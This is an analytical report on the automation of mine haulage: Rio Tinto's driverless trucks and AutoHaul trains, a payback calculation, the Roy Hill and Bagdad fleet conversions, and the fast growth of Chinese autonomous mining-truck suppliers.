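A comparison between mines cannot isolate the effect of removing the driver, because the mines also differ in other ways. Rio Tinto first put driverless trucks into new and expanding pits, and young pits tend to be shallower, with shorter hauls. The trucks were also often new, so they probably broke down less. A mine that adopts them has to keep its roads smoother and its maps up to date, which might also help a staffed fleet. Managers also watch a prestigious new system closely, and according to Russell's slides, the trucks need continual supervision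 to perform at their best.

The company's drills allow a better comparison because it measured them at the same mine before and after automation, which rules out differences between mines. At West Angelas, driverless drills raised "use of availability" by around 10% and cut operating costs by 8%, though other changes over the same period might explain that result. Use of availability normally means the share of a machine's serviceable hours in which it works, so extra time in the workshop doesn't lower it. Shane Roulstone, an official of the Australian Workers' Union, has said that driverless trucks take longer to service and that automated drills repeatedly break expensive rods. Mining companies replied that the extra downtime was marginal, and several disputed the problem with the rods.

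The gains are hard to find in the company's overall costs. If a fifth of the trucks ran 15% more cheaply in 2016, the average cost of running the fleet fell by about 3%, and haulage is only one part of the cost of mining. Rio Tinto's cash cost per tonne in the Pilbara fell by 8% that year, from $14.9 to $13.7, so most of the fall must have come from elsewhere. The company also credited better maintenance schedules and cheaper contracts. *More than Machines* (Hendershot, 2018) reports Rio Tinto's forecast that automation would save the iron ore division A$500 million a year from 2021.

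Total output is also a poor test of the trucks, because older deposits were running out while the fleet was being automated. First-half production in the Pilbara reached a record in 2018, when staffed trucks still did most of the work. Rio Tinto (2026) announced its highest first-half production since then, but output was still not above the 2018 record, even though most of the fleet had been automated. In 2024, productivity improvements added 10 million tonnes, which did not fully make up for depletion.

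A gain of 10–15% in working hours is plausible, because it matches the time that staffed trucks would lose to breaks and shift changes, and Rio Tinto's figures have stayed in that range for a decade. The cost savings are less certain because they depend on which costs the company counted. Rio Tinto has not disclosed how much it spent on automation in the Pilbara, though outside observers estimate several billion dollars.

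### A payback example

The example below estimates how long a mine would take to recover the cost of going driverless, first with 10 trucks and then with 50. It uses US dollars, ignores interest, and marks every invented number as assumed.

At five drivers per truck, each costing the mine $150,000 a year (assumed) including flights and housing, the labour saving is $750,000 a truck.

Rio Tinto's driverless trucks each work 1,000 hours a year more than staffed ones. Assuming a staffed truck works 7,000 hours a year, seven driverless trucks do the work of eight staffed ones. The eighth truck would have cost $4 million at the 2014 price, or $400,000 a year over an assumed life of ten years. Its five drivers would have cost another $750,000 a year. Avoiding both saves $1.15 million a year, or about $160,000 per driverless truck.

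The mine also needs people to supervise the fleet. The BBC reports one controller for every 25 trucks at Rio Tinto, the same ratio that Haight and Burgess-Limerick's interviewee gave. With a "builder" beside each controller and five people to fill each seat, a fleet of 10 trucks needs ten control-room workers and a fleet of 50 needs twenty. Each worker is assumed to cost as much as a driver.

| Per truck | Fleet of 10 | Fleet of 50 |
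|---|---|---|
| Drivers saved, per year (cost per driver assumed) | $750,000 | $750,000 |
| Value of extra hours, per year (base hours, truck life and driver cost assumed) | $160,000 | $160,000 |
| Control-room staff, per year (cost per worker assumed) | −$150,000 | −$60,000 |
| Share of $2 million a year for network and software support (assumed) | −$200,000 | −$40,000 |
| **Net saving per year** | **$560,000** | **$810,000** |
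| Fitting the truck (assumed) | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Share of $15 million for the network and control room (assumed) | $1,500,000 | $300,000 |
| **Total initial cost** | **$2,500,000** | **$1,300,000** |
| **Payback period** | **4.5 years** | **1.6 years** |

The trucks are identical in both columns, and almost all of the difference comes from spreading fixed costs over more of them. If the network and control room cost $5 million instead of $15 million (assumed), the small fleet's payback period falls to 2.7 years, while the large fleet's hardly changes. Cheaper systems should therefore lead smaller mines to automate. Caterpillar reports such a shift in *Milestone*, saying that the early adopters were large mines with more than 70 trucks and that automation can now pay off at mines with fewer than 15. Caterpillar wants to sell trucks to those smaller mines, but its claim is consistent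 with these calculations.

Wages matter just as much. If each worker costs $30,000 a year instead of $150,000 (assumed) and nothing else changes, the fleet of 10 saves nothing, and the fleet of 50 takes more than seven years to pay back its cost. Trucks that are worth buying in the Pilbara can therefore be a poor investment where wages are low and drivers live nearby.

The example leaves out production lost during conversion, which would lengthen both periods, and extra ore sold, which could shorten them a great deal. It also counts every driver's pay as a saving. But Rio Tinto says nobody has lost a job because of automation, so its savings depend on moving drivers into jobs it would otherwise have hired someone to fill.

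### AutoHaul, the driverless railway

Rio Tinto's trains posed a similar problem on a larger scale. A round trip from port to mine takes about 40 hours, including loading and unloading, and a staffed train had to change drivers twice a day. Lilleyman said that stopping the train for each change took 20 to 30 minutes and restarting it took another 20. The stops used up 6–7% of the day, and the company had to drive the crews to meet their trains in the desert.

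Rio Tinto had considered automation since the 1990s, according to Jackson, who interviewed one of its rail managers for Railway Gazette International in 2019. It studied the idea in 2006 and 2007, tried it on one line, and paused during the downturn of 2009 and 2010. ZDNet's *Rio Tinto reboots robot trains for US$518m* describes AutoHaul, which the board approved in 2012 with a budget of $518 million, as the company's second attempt. Rio Tinto planned to run the first driverless train in 2014 and finish the project a year later.

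A driver still prepares each train, connects it to the control centre in Perth and switches on automatic operation from outside the cab. Software then drives the train, while a separate protection system limits how far it may go. Cameras and obstacle detectors monitor the level crossings. If something blocks a crossing, the system shortens the stretch of track that the train may enter, much as traffic-control software does for a haul truck, so the train stops before the crossing. Drivers still drive the trains at the ports, in the coastal yards and at the loading stations of two mines.

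Fitting all this to a working railway was awkward because the company had to pass 224 locomotives and 13,000 wagons through its workshops while the line ran at full capacity. It laid the new signalling over the old, with a switch in the cab so that drivers could use either.

Software caused the longest delay. In September 2015 Lilleyman called AutoHaul "really a software project" and expected it to be complete around the middle of 2016. By then, three and a half years into the project, technicians had equipped close to 90% of the locomotives and developers had finished 86% of the software. Mining Technology's *Pilbara mine*, from 2016, attributes the delay to software faults and to communication errors between the trains and their base, which were thought to affect more than 1,300 km of track. A loaded train weighs about 29,000 tonnes and needs 2 km to stop, so even an occasional lost connection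 was serious. In April 2016 the company cut its production forecast for 2017 from 350 million tonnes to between 330 and 340 million because of the delay. By the end of that year it had moved completion to the end of 2018, about three years after the software was 86% finished.

The trains cross public roads, and Rio Tinto needed permission from Australia's Office of the National Rail Safety Regulator to run them without drivers. Railway Age's *Rio Tinto completes Pilbara automation* dates the approval to May 2018. According to Jackson, the system was broadly complete by mid-2017, and the company then ran trains automatically with a driver on board to supervise. Approval therefore came at most about a year after the technology was ready, and the company used part of that time to gain experience with supervised trains. Waiting for approval cannot explain most of a three-year delay, especially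 as the company had set the 2018 date before it reached that stage.

On 10 July 2018 a loaded train travelled more than 280 km from Tom Price mine to the port of Cape Lambert with nobody on board. It was the first such delivery, but there had been earlier autonomous runs. Rio Tinto had reported an autonomous pilot journey in 2014, at a time when drivers still rode along, and Hendershot describes a fully autonomous run of about 100 km in 2017.

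Rio Tinto declared AutoHaul deployed at the end of 2018. Its *World first autonomous trains deployed* gives the cost as $940 million, 81% over the original budget. Some of the overrun may be due to the railway's growth after the project was approved. *Rio Tinto invests US$518 million in autonomous trains for Pilbara iron ore* lists 148 locomotives at the time of approval, about two-thirds of the number in Jackson's account.

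Once the trains could run alone, Rio Tinto converted them quickly. By February 2019, seven months after the first delivery by a driverless train, 51 of the company's 57 trains were driverless. The company left out the other six because their rolling stock was near the end of its life. The trucks took about sixteen years to reach a similar share. A mine can start with a few driverless trucks and add more, but most of the railway's equipment had to be in place before the first train could run alone. The company therefore worked on the railway for more than six years before it took any drivers out of regular service.

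Rio Tinto reports that train journey times now vary less. Trips on one section take about 25 minutes and used to vary by five minutes either way, depending on the driver. The software reduced this to 30 seconds, so controllers can rely on trains to meet at passing loops on the single-track sections. According to *Rio Tinto rolls out ‘world’s biggest robot’ in Pilbara*, the company also says it has eliminated almost 1.5 million km a year of road travel by train crews. In 2015 Lilleyman put that travel at 70,000 km a week, or 3.6 million km a year, so either the earlier figure covered more journeys or more than half of the driving remains.

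Shaun Robertson, the rail manager Jackson interviewed, called the payback "very attractive" but gave no figure. A faster railway adds output only when the mines have more ore to send, and shipments did not jump when the trains started. The company shipped 338 million tonnes in 2018 and, after operational problems at its Brockman mines, expected to produce between 320 and 330 million in 2019.

The system has also had at least one serious failure. According to Roulstone, a driverless train ran into the back of a broken-down train around 2024. Workers had been repairing the broken-down train at the front but got clear before the impact.

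## Converting two working mines, Roy Hill and Bagdad

Rio Tinto's driverless fleet grew fastest once the company began converting trucks it already owned. There is a fairly complete record of how long each stage took in two later conversions, both at mines that had to keep producing throughout. Hancock, the Australian mining group led by Gina Rinehart, spent nearly six years converting Roy Hill, an iron ore mine in the Pilbara with trucks from two manufacturers. The American copper producer Freeport-McMoRan took about two and a half years at its Bagdad mine in Arizona, where it converted only Caterpillar trucks.

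### Roy Hill from 2020 to 2025

Roy Hill signed its first contract with the Swedish equipment company Epiroc in early 2020. MQ World (2020) describes a plan to convert 77 Hitachi and Caterpillar trucks. Epiroc would test up to eight first and start on the rest in mid-2021. The software came from ASI Mining, an American firm in which Epiroc held a 34% stake. Roy Hill already had a remote operations centre in Perth, about 1,100 km away, and had recently automated its drills. Radlink, a communications company, helped prepare the wireless network.

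The full rollout should have begun in mid-2021, but according to Epiroc the first trucks only started continuous driverless operation that July. They then spent a year and a half in a dedicated autonomous zone, where they worked with two excavators and met support vehicles at intersections, loading areas and dumps. In January 2023 Epiroc (2023) announced that testing had ended, with ten trucks converted, and said they were more productive than the staffed fleet. However, ten trucks in their own zone had favourable conditions, so this result is a weak guide to how a full fleet would perform.

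The rollout began in March 2023, about twenty months late. By then the plan covered 96 trucks, and Epiroc (2023) had booked an order worth about A$70 million to convert some of them, its largest automation order to that point. Epiroc expected the project to run until 2024. In October 2025 Epiroc (2025) reported that it had fitted all the trucks, by then 78, but only 60 had switched to driverless operation. The company expected to finish by December, and Evans puts completion in late 2025, about a year behind the 2023 schedule.

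More than 200 support vehicles, a larger group than the haul trucks, needed positioning and communications equipment before they could enter the autonomous zone. Mining Monthly's *Roy Hill robots rolling*, written about three months into the rollout, reports a plan to equip 19 a month. At that rate the job would have taken less than a year, but in October 2025 Epiroc still listed the support vehicles' communications among the unfinished work.

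### Why 96 trucks became 78

Oates (2023), in *Roy Hill rolls out driverless trucks to create world's largest autonomous mine*, lists the 96 trucks as 54 Caterpillar 793Fs, 24 Hitachi EH5000s and 18 Hitachi EH4000s. The numbers of 793Fs and EH5000s are unchanged in the final fleet of 78, so the 18 missing trucks are the EH4000s. Roy Hill had even ordered conversion kits for them, according to Self Drive News' *Roy Hill orders 18 autonomous truck kits from ASI Mining*. Epiroc described the 78 as all the haul trucks at the mine, which suggests that the EH4000s were removed from Roy Hill rather than kept in use with drivers.

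Epiroc gave no reason for the change in its completion announcement. The mine may no longer have needed the EH4000s if each driverless truck did more work than a staffed one, or it may have decided that a third truck model wasn't worth supporting. The final fleet is one truck larger than the 77 in the first contract, so Roy Hill seems to have dropped an expansion it added after that contract and converted about as many trucks as it first intended.

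### Bagdad's preparations

Freeport approved the Bagdad project in mid-2023 and allowed three years for it. The company expected to spend the first two years fitting the trucks and installing supporting systems, according to International Mining's *Freeport says Bagdad to have first fully autonomous mining truck fleet*. *Productivity and innovation spotlight on automation at IMARC 2025* (Roberts, 2025) puts the cost at about $80 million for 33 trucks. That is $2.4 million a truck, or 60% of what a new one cost in 2014.

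Freeport gave safety as one reason for the conversion. It also expected to cut idling by 10,000 hours a year, according to Caterpillar's *Freeport-McMoRan to convert fleet of Cat® 793 trucks at its Bagdad mine* (2023), or about 50 minutes a day for each truck by my calculation. Hiring and housing were another concern. Freeport-McMoRan's *Bagdad Connects* (2026), a newsletter for local residents, lists 160 vacancies at a mine with 1,080 employees, even after the conversion. Freeport is also considering more than doubling Bagdad's ore-processing capacity. According to the newsletter, driverless haulage makes expansion possible and reduces the need for entry-level drivers.

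Much of the early work was construction. Pitts (2026), in Skillings, reports that Freeport upgraded the mine's communications networks, widened its roads and built a command centre. Engineers still disagree about how wide such roads should be, according to *Mine Planning Adaptations for the Integration of Autonomous Haulage Systems* (2026), a review of 45 studies. Driverless trucks follow their routes more exactly than human drivers do, which could justify narrower roads but also means their wheels wear the same strips of road on every trip.

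Freeport-McMoRan's *Infrastructure Improvements Nearing Completion for Bagdad Autonomous Project* (2025) describes the project in January 2025, about eighteen months after approval. The command centre was almost ready, as were two tunnels that would let pickups reach their work without crossing the autonomous zone. Technicians had fully equipped only two trucks, and at least one of them still had a driver. The command centre opened that May and put ordinary dispatching and control of the driverless trucks in one room, according to Freeport-McMoRan's *Bagdad’s Autonomous Command Center Comes Online* (2025).

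Everyone who drove in the pit had to train for the change. Freeport bought a simulator with wraparound screens, in which trainees drive a Ford pickup among driverless haul trucks. Its designers used video, photographs and drone footage of Bagdad so that trainees could practise on roads they knew. Simulating a pickup makes sense because the people most at risk from driverless trucks are those who still drive near them.

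### Bagdad's handover, zone by zone

Freeport planned to begin in February 2025 with two trucks in an area isolated from the staffed fleet. Most of the tests concerned safety, such as whether a truck stopped for an obstruction, stayed on its route and kept to the right speed. If those went well, four trucks would start production in a pushback, a section of pit wall that miners dig back to widen the mine. A larger pushback would follow. For part of this period, staffed and driverless trucks would work side by side, and controllers would coordinate their movements to keep them apart as far as possible.

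Pitts reports that all 33 driverless trucks were running by August 2025, while seven staffed trucks worked in a separate area. Freeport planned to withdraw those seven at the end of the year. Freeport-McMoRan's *Bagdad Autonomous Haulage Passes 50-million-Ton Mark* (2026) gives a slightly later date, with all 33 trucks "fully in production by October". The company's annual results, reprinted by The Mining Record, list the conversion as completed in 2025, roughly half a year ahead of the original three-year schedule.

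### Where the time went

The table compares the two projects. It counts Bagdad's first driverless work from the planned date of February 2025.

| Stage | Roy Hill | Bagdad |
|---|---|---|
| Contract or approval to first driverless work | 17 months | about 20 months |
| First driverless work to all converted trucks running | about 53 months | about 6 months |
| All converted trucks running to end of staffed haulage | none | about 4 months |
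| **Total** | **about 70 months** | **about 30 months** |
| Trucks converted | 78 | 33 |

Both mines needed about a year and a half before a truck could work by itself, and nearly all the difference in their conversion times arose after that. Roy Hill then spent twenty months proving the system on a few trucks. Epiroc and ASI Mining were still developing that system, whereas Bagdad's supplier, Caterpillar, had been selling its system for more than a decade.

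Roy Hill's rollout was also slower than Bagdad's after testing ended. Epiroc fitted 68 trucks at Roy Hill between January 2023 and October 2025, about two a month. Bagdad went from two equipped trucks in December 2024 to 33 in August 2025, about four a month. At that pace, Epiroc would have finished Roy Hill's trucks by the middle of 2024, so its original schedule was fairly reasonable for the trucks alone.

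Fitting the trucks took only a modest part of the time at Bagdad. At four a month, 33 trucks take about eight months, and much of that work overlapped with testing and handover. Freeport spent longer beforehand, ordering equipment and building the network, roads, tunnels and command centre. Mines that already have a good network and wide roads could presumably shorten that earlier stage.

The time spent reorganising work is harder to isolate, because training and new procedures went on alongside construction. It is easiest to see in the delays after the trucks were ready. Once every truck was running, Bagdad needed about two months to get the fleet fully into production and two more to retire the staffed trucks. By October 2025, Roy Hill had 18 fitted trucks that were not yet working without drivers, and putting them to driverless work took perhaps two months. Reorganising took at least this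 long at each mine, since staff had been learning the new system for much longer.

Lakshmi Anitha, who leads automation training at Epiroc, told Evans that gaps in mindset and decision-making are usually bigger than gaps in technical ability. Her job may incline her to this view, but Freeport similarly describes staff changing processes and workflows as the fleet grew, and learning some lessons only in live production. Anitha advises mines to start training people before the trucks go live and to find early enthusiasts who can help their colleagues.

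The reorganisation also created more jobs than the usual comparison of drivers with controllers suggests. According to Pitts, Freeport kept more than 200 truck drivers by moving them to other work, such as operating shovels or supporting the driverless system. That is consistent with Komatsu's ratio of five drivers per truck, which gives 200 drivers for the 33 converted trucks and the seven staffed ones. Freeport has also added about 100 jobs to support driverless operation, including controllers, "builders" and pit technicians, or about three jobs per converted truck.

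*Mine Planning Adaptations for the Integration of Autonomous Haulage Systems* cites a much lower figure from earlier work, less than 0.8 people per driverless truck, compared with 4.5 per staffed truck. Some of Bagdad's 100 jobs may be temporary, or may also serve the rest of the mine. But if most of them last, the net saving is about half of the mine's driver positions, far less than the payback example for the Pilbara assumed.

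### Output during and after conversion

Driverless trucks at Roy Hill took more than four years to move their first 250 million tonnes, a total they reached in October 2025. They moved the next 250 million in about thirteen months, according to The Construction Index's *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes* (2026), mostly because more trucks had gone driverless. The trucks' total includes waste rock. *Roy Hill enters second decade of running Pilbara ore mine from Perth* (Shahid, 2026) gives a separate figure of more than 500 million tonnes for the ore the mine has shipped since 2015, including the years when every truck had a driver.

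Trip data provide a rough check on performance. In January 2026, Epiroc's *LinkOA delivers at scale* (2026) reported 300 million tonnes, 1.2 million trips and 7 million km, or about 250 tonnes and 6 km per round trip. The hauls were therefore about as long as those at Gaby. At the average rate since then, each of the 78 trucks moves about 3.1 million tonnes a year, compared with 4.4 million at Gaby in its first full year. Gaby's trucks carried bigger loads, which explains about half the gap. The rest could come from waiting, maintenance or spare capacity. These figures don't show how Roy Hill's staffed trucks would have performed.

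Shipments did not rise during the rollout. Argus' *Australia’s Hancock to cut Roy Hill iron ore production* (2026) estimates them at 66 million tonnes in 2022, 66.6 million in 2023 and 63.7 million in 2024. The company reported 61.6 million for the year to June 2025, when record rain and a cyclone interrupted work. Conversion may have contributed to the fall, but shipments are a poor measure of haulage because Roy Hill now moves nearly four tonnes of material for every tonne it ships, and its processing plant, railway and port also limit what it can sell.

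Hancock announced in June 2026 that it would mine less material at Roy Hill, mainly by digging less waste, while keeping production above 63 million tonnes a year. The change should extend the mine's life by a decade. The company will therefore spread the fixed costs of its new system over fewer tonnes each year, but for more years.

In spring 2026, the total hauled by Bagdad's driverless trucks passed 50 million tons. Freeport did not publish a comparable total for staffed trucks, so we can't tell from this figure whether automation raised or lowered production. The company called the fleet the largest of its kind in North America, but Roberts reports that the Canadian oil producer Suncor has 91 driverless trucks at one oil sands site.

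### Why mixed fleets are hard to automate

A trained driver can switch from a Caterpillar truck to a Hitachi one, but a driverless system has to steer, brake and tip each model through that model's own electronics. It must also allow for differences in turning and stopping distance when it reserves sections of road for trucks, so engineers have to repeat much of the fitting and testing for every model. At Roy Hill they also had to connect the new software to the mine's existing dispatching program from Wenco, a Hitachi subsidiary. ASI Mining's *Roy Hill plots new path for end to end automation* describes plans to work closely with both companies, so even a third party's system depended on a truck maker's cooperation.

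All the trucks in an area also need to follow the same traffic control system. If Caterpillar's software directed some trucks and Hitachi's directed others, both could reserve the same stretch of road at once unless they constantly exchanged data. A mine could give each make its own part of the pit, but then it couldn't send a spare truck to whichever shovel needed one. Rio Tinto largely avoided the problem in its first conversions by keeping to Komatsu trucks at Brockman 4 and Caterpillar trucks at Marandoo.

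### What dependence on one supplier costs

Buying everything from the truck maker is simpler. At Bagdad, Caterpillar supplied the trucks, the conversion kits and the control software, and helped with deployment and training. But Bagdad has enough ore for more than 80 years, so Freeport will have to replace its trucks several times. To use a rival's cheaper truck, Freeport would have to adapt it to Caterpillar's system or change the system for the whole pit. Caterpillar can take that into account when it sets its prices, though it may not have done so yet.

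Some mining companies want to avoid this position. The gold producer Gold Fields lists an end to vendor lock-in among its aims for automation, according to conference slides published by AusIMM (2025), Australia's professional body for mining. Robotics & Automation News (2020) quotes Patrick Hald, ASI Mining's general manager, as saying that the Roy Hill contract showed demand for a more open supplier, particularly for converting existing trucks.

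Roy Hill can now choose more freely among truck makers, but it depends on Epiroc. Epiroc bought the rest of ASI Mining in 2024 and renamed the software LinkOA, and in 2025 it took full ownership of Radlink, which had worked on the mine's network. Epiroc earned about 300 million Swedish kronor from the project in the third quarter of 2025 alone, or about A$42 million at the exchange rate of its 2023 order, and it expects further revenue every year. Epiroc's *Annual and Sustainability Report 2025* promotes the system as a way to avoid lock-in. This is fair for trucks, since Epiroc doesn't make haul trucks of this size and has little reason to favour one brand. But replacing LinkOA would mean refitting 78 trucks and more than 200 support vehicles.

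Roy Hill's choice also made the conversion take longer. In the payback example, each truck in a large fleet saves $810,000 a year, so a year's delay for 68 trucks costs about $55 million. The mixed fleet caused only part of the delay, because Epiroc and ASI Mining also finished developing their product at Roy Hill. The next mine to buy the system for the same truck models should be able to skip much of that work.

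## China's surface mines since 2020

Hancock took nearly six years to make 78 trucks driverless at Roy Hill. In almost the same period, EACON, a Beijing company founded in 2018, went from its first deployment at a mine to 2,580 active driverless trucks, J-Stories' figure for the end of 2025. EACON develops an autonomous haulage system and fits it to trucks made by other companies, mostly at coal mines.

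GlobalData counted 562 autonomous and autonomous-ready trucks at China's surface mines in July 2024, 2,090 a year later and 3,843 in July 2026, about two-thirds of the world total. Mining Technology reported in 2025 that the world total was expected to approach 5,000 by the end of 2030. It passed 5,000 within a year, and China accounted for nearly all the growth.

The table sets GlobalData's counts beside the figures of EACON and CiDi, a rival founded in 2017.

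| Date | GlobalData's count for China | EACON | CiDi |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2022 | – | 52 active | – |
| End of 2023 | – | 308 active | – |
| July 2024 | 562 | – | – |
| End of 2024 | – | 1,003 active | 203 delivered |
| Mid-2025 | 2,090 | – | 414 delivered |
| End of 2025 | – | 2,580 active | – |
| July–August 2026 | 3,843 | over 3,000 delivered | over 1,900 shipped |

These trucks are much smaller than those in the Pilbara, so the counts overstate how much rock they move. J-Stories reports that EACON's fleet hauled 308 million cubic metres in 2025. At an assumed two tonnes per cubic metre, that is about 600 million tonnes, or as much as 200 of Roy Hill's trucks would move in a year.

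### Why the makers' totals exceed the count

EACON claims on its website to have delivered more than 3,000 trucks worldwide up to August 2026 (quoted in Skillings, 2026). CiDi's cumulative shipments total 1,900, according to *CiDi reports 1,900 autonomous mining trucks shipped as deployment scales* (Gonzalez, 2026). Together, these figures exceed GlobalData's count for China by about 1,000, before adding any other supplier.

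Part of the gap comes from what the companies count, such as trucks that have since left service. In September 2025, for example, EACON signed a letter of intent to sell 190 older trucks it had used for pilots and demonstrations. CiDi also counts systems sold without a truck. Its deliveries up to the end of 2024 were 143 trucks and 60 separate systems, according to its Hong Kong listing application. Barchart's *A New Benchmark for Specialized Technology Stocks in Hong Kong* also combines the two in its figure of 414 for June 2025.

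GlobalData has probably also missed many trucks. EACON alone averaged 482 active driverless trucks in the first nine months of 2024, and it estimated its share of China's active fleet at 40% at the end of that year. Those figures imply about 1,200 active trucks nationwide when GlobalData found 562, and about 2,500 by December, more than GlobalData found seven months later. The growth was still real, as EACON's average fleet tripled between the first nine months of 2024 and the same months of 2025.

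Adding truck makers' figures to these would count many vehicles twice, because a truck built by one company with another's driving system could appear in both companies' totals. GlobalData ranks Tonly, a manufacturer in Shaanxi province, as the leading maker of driverless mining trucks, followed by LGMG, another Chinese company, and then Komatsu and Caterpillar.

Rankings also depend on definitions. CiDi called itself China's largest supplier of driverless mining trucks in 2024 by revenue from product sales, but Pandaily's *CiDi Opens Hong Kong IPO with US$70 Million in Cornerstone Commitments* places it third in the market. EACON earns much of its revenue from hauling rock, which a ranking by product sales leaves out.

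Estimates of the driverless share of China's mining trucks also vary. *Autonomous vehicles may become mainstream in mines* (Nordqvist, 2026) cites a Reuters estimate of roughly 10%. Zhitongcaijing's *Driverless driving in mining areas is an optimal commercial track* puts the whole fleet at nearly 100,000, so 10% would be almost 10,000 trucks. GlobalData's count implies a share of only about 4%.

Sales figures suggest a share between the two. Tiger Brokers' *Leading Autonomous Mining Vehicle Firm EACON Nears Hong Kong IPO* reports that driverless models rose from 1.1% of mining-truck sales in 2021 to 16.1% in 2025. EACON's trucks are expected to last about seven years. If that is typical, Chinese mines replace about 14,000 trucks a year, and at the 2025 share about 2,300 of the replacements would be driverless. Adding these to the 2,500 driverless trucks already at work and the 1,500 that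 EACON estimates mines added in the first half of 2026 gives 6,300, or about 6% of the fleet.

### Government targets and accident policy

In February 2020, eight central government bodies issued guidance that large coal mines should be largely automated by 2025, with driverless haulage at surface mines. CiDi launched its system that June, and EACON first deployed its own in July. Both companies must have begun development well before the guidance, but it gave them good reason to expect customers.

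The target fits the pattern of adoption fairly well. J-Stories reports that EACON serves 19 of the 41 Chinese surface coal mines with an approved capacity above 10 million tonnes a year. Many of its customers, including CHN Energy and State Power Investment Corporation, are state-owned, and the government can press them to meet a target even when the savings are uncertain.

The reason for the timing is less clear. EACON had only 52 active trucks at the end of 2022, almost three years after the guidance, and its fleet grew fastest as the 2025 deadline approached. Mines may have been hurrying to meet the deadline. They may also have been waiting for trials to finish, since the largest mining groups completed their early trials in 2022 and 2023.

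Accidents added to the pressure. In February 2023 a slope collapsed at a surface coal mine in Alxa, Inner Mongolia, and killed 53 people. Driverless trucks leave fewer people in the pit when a slope collapses. In 2024 the mine-safety regulator and other bodies set a further target for machines to take over at least 30% of dangerous or arduous jobs in coal mines by 2026. The expansion had already begun by then. Caixin Global's *China's Eacon Group, Masters of Autonomous Mining Technology* (2025) dates EACON's 200th truck to October 2023, eight months after the collapse, so the company had probably won much of that work before the collapse. Accident policy therefore explains the growth after 2024 better than it explains the first large fleets.

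The government also helped less directly. Public grants supported research by Teng and colleagues, one of whom works for Waytous, another Chinese supplier. EACON leads the working group that drafts standards for driverless surface mines and runs a laboratory with the mine-safety regulator. These roles probably speed up approval, but they also give EACON influence over the rules for its own product.

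### Drivers, wages and small trucks

Mines had trouble finding drivers even where workers did not have to fly in. In *Unmanned driving system under 5G network conditions at Bayan Obo Iron Mine*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues describe an ageing workforce at a mine in Inner Mongolia that opened in 1957. They report that young people were reluctant to take the job, recruitment was getting harder, and fatigue and blind spots contributed to frequent accidents at night. Most of them work at the mine and one works for its supplier of driverless technology, so they had reason to stress these problems.

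Each truck at Bayan Obo needs three or four drivers, compared with Komatsu's figure of five. Chinese wages are also far below those in the Pilbara, and in the earlier payback example, a large fleet took more than seven years to pay for itself at low wages. But that example used $4 million trucks, and Chinese mines mostly buy much smaller and cheaper ones.

Customers paid EACON an average of 1.4–2.4 million yuan (about $200,000–340,000) for a driverless truck. A mine could buy ten of them for less than the 2014 price of one large haul truck. If each carries 90 tonnes, a common size in China, the price is at most about $3,800 per tonne of capacity, compared with about $11,000 for a 360-tonne truck without driverless equipment.

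Small trucks also make drivers a bigger part of the cost. A mine needs four 90-tonne trucks to carry as much per trip as one 360-tonne truck, and 12–16 drivers instead of five. Assuming a Chinese driver costs 120,000 yuan a year, the drivers of one 90-tonne truck cost about 420,000 yuan a year, or 18–30% of the truck's price. The equivalent figure in the Pilbara example is 19%. Removing the driver can therefore be as attractive in China as in Australia, relative to the truck's price, even though Chinese wages are lower.

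Low prices make trials cheaper too. Rio Tinto committed at least $50 million to its first five trucks, enough to buy about 150 of EACON's most expensive ones. Small trucks also wear out sooner, so a mine can introduce driverless models as it replaces its fleet, without converting trucks that still have years of work left.

### Battery-electric trucks

By October 2026 EACON had installed its system on more than 1,500 battery-electric trucks, according to *Battery Electric Use Of China Autonomous Truck Solution Soar* (Edstrom, 2026). That is roughly half of all its deliveries. Tonly has also contracted to supply 800 driverless electric trucks to Xinjiang Hanxiang, a customer in western China, but Skillings notes that the companies have not published a detailed timetable.

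Electric trucks suit automation in some respects, because software can control an electric motor directly and a dispatching program can schedule charging along with loading and dumping. But the main link between electrification and automation may be timing. A mine that is already replacing diesel trucks to save fuel can order driverless ones at the same time, so it goes through only one round of purchasing and disruption. In that case, electrification led mines to automate sooner without making automation more profitable.

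When a mine replaces a staffed diesel truck with a driverless electric one, any reduction in cost per tonne comes from cheaper energy as well as from removing the driver. Separating the two effects would require a comparison with staffed electric trucks.

### Specialist firms and their investors

At Bagdad, Freeport had to pay for the trucks, the network and the command centre before it could run a driverless fleet. EACON lets mines start with much less money up front. Under one type of contract, EACON owns and operates the trucks and charges for each cubic metre of material they move. Under the other, the customer buys or leases the trucks and usually pays EACON a smaller fee to drive them, between 0.44 and 2.65 yuan per cubic metre.

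Customers grew more willing to own the trucks as the technology was shown to work. They owned 60 of the 308 active trucks at the end of 2023 and 1,143 of 2,020 by September 2025. EACON had taken much of the early risk for them, including the risk that the trucks would haul too little to cover their cost.

The service was also cheap. EACON's average charge for hauling with its own trucks fell from 5.0 yuan per cubic metre in 2023 to 3.6 in the first nine months of 2025, when its gross margin on this work was 0.5%. Differences in distance and slope explain some of the fall. CiDi also set low prices to enter the market and made a gross loss on its first large mining project in 2022. Its gross margin on mining products rose from −22.7% that year to 22.2% in 2024.

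Investors covered the losses. EACON lost about 1.4 billion yuan between the start of 2022 and September 2025, or about 680,000 yuan for each truck active at the end of that period. The total includes research and some accounting charges, so not all of it subsidized customers. EACON's loss narrowed to 189 million yuan in the first half of 2026, from 236 million a year earlier. CiDi lost 580 million yuan on revenue of 410 million in 2024, according to Bamboo Works' *Autonomous truck maker Cidi launches $180 million IPO*.

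Both companies have since raised money on the Hong Kong stock exchange, CiDi in December 2025 and EACON in July 2026. EACON raised about HK$2.3 billion (EACON 2026), and its main investors included the truck maker XCMG and the mining company Zijin, which is also a customer. Such investors may accept a lower return because the technology also benefits their own businesses.

Both suppliers depend on a few large buyers. EACON's five largest customers provided 76% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2025, and the largest provided 44%. CiDi's figures for 2024 were 80% and 37%. Bamboo Works' *CiDi sets IPO course with its self-driving trucks* reports that average revenue per customer in CiDi's driverless business reached 39 million yuan in the first half of 2024, compared with 6.2 million in all of 2023.

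This concentration helped the fleet grow quickly, because one mining group could order hundreds of trucks after a successful trial. EACON's two biggest fleets had 509 and 488 trucks by late 2025, together more than a third of its active total. But a few cancelled projects could slow growth sharply. In 2025 about 5% of the trucks EACON owned stood idle because mine owners had suspended work and wanted the trucks to stay on site.

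### Mixing driverless and staffed trucks

Chinese suppliers also made it easier to convert a mine gradually. CiDi put 56 driverless trucks to work at a mine with about 500 staffed ones, in what it called the world's largest mixed fleet. The mine could gain experience with driverless trucks without replacing the staffed ones or setting aside a separate pit. Mixing the two may slow the driverless trucks, since Rio Tinto's could go faster with fewer staffed machines nearby.

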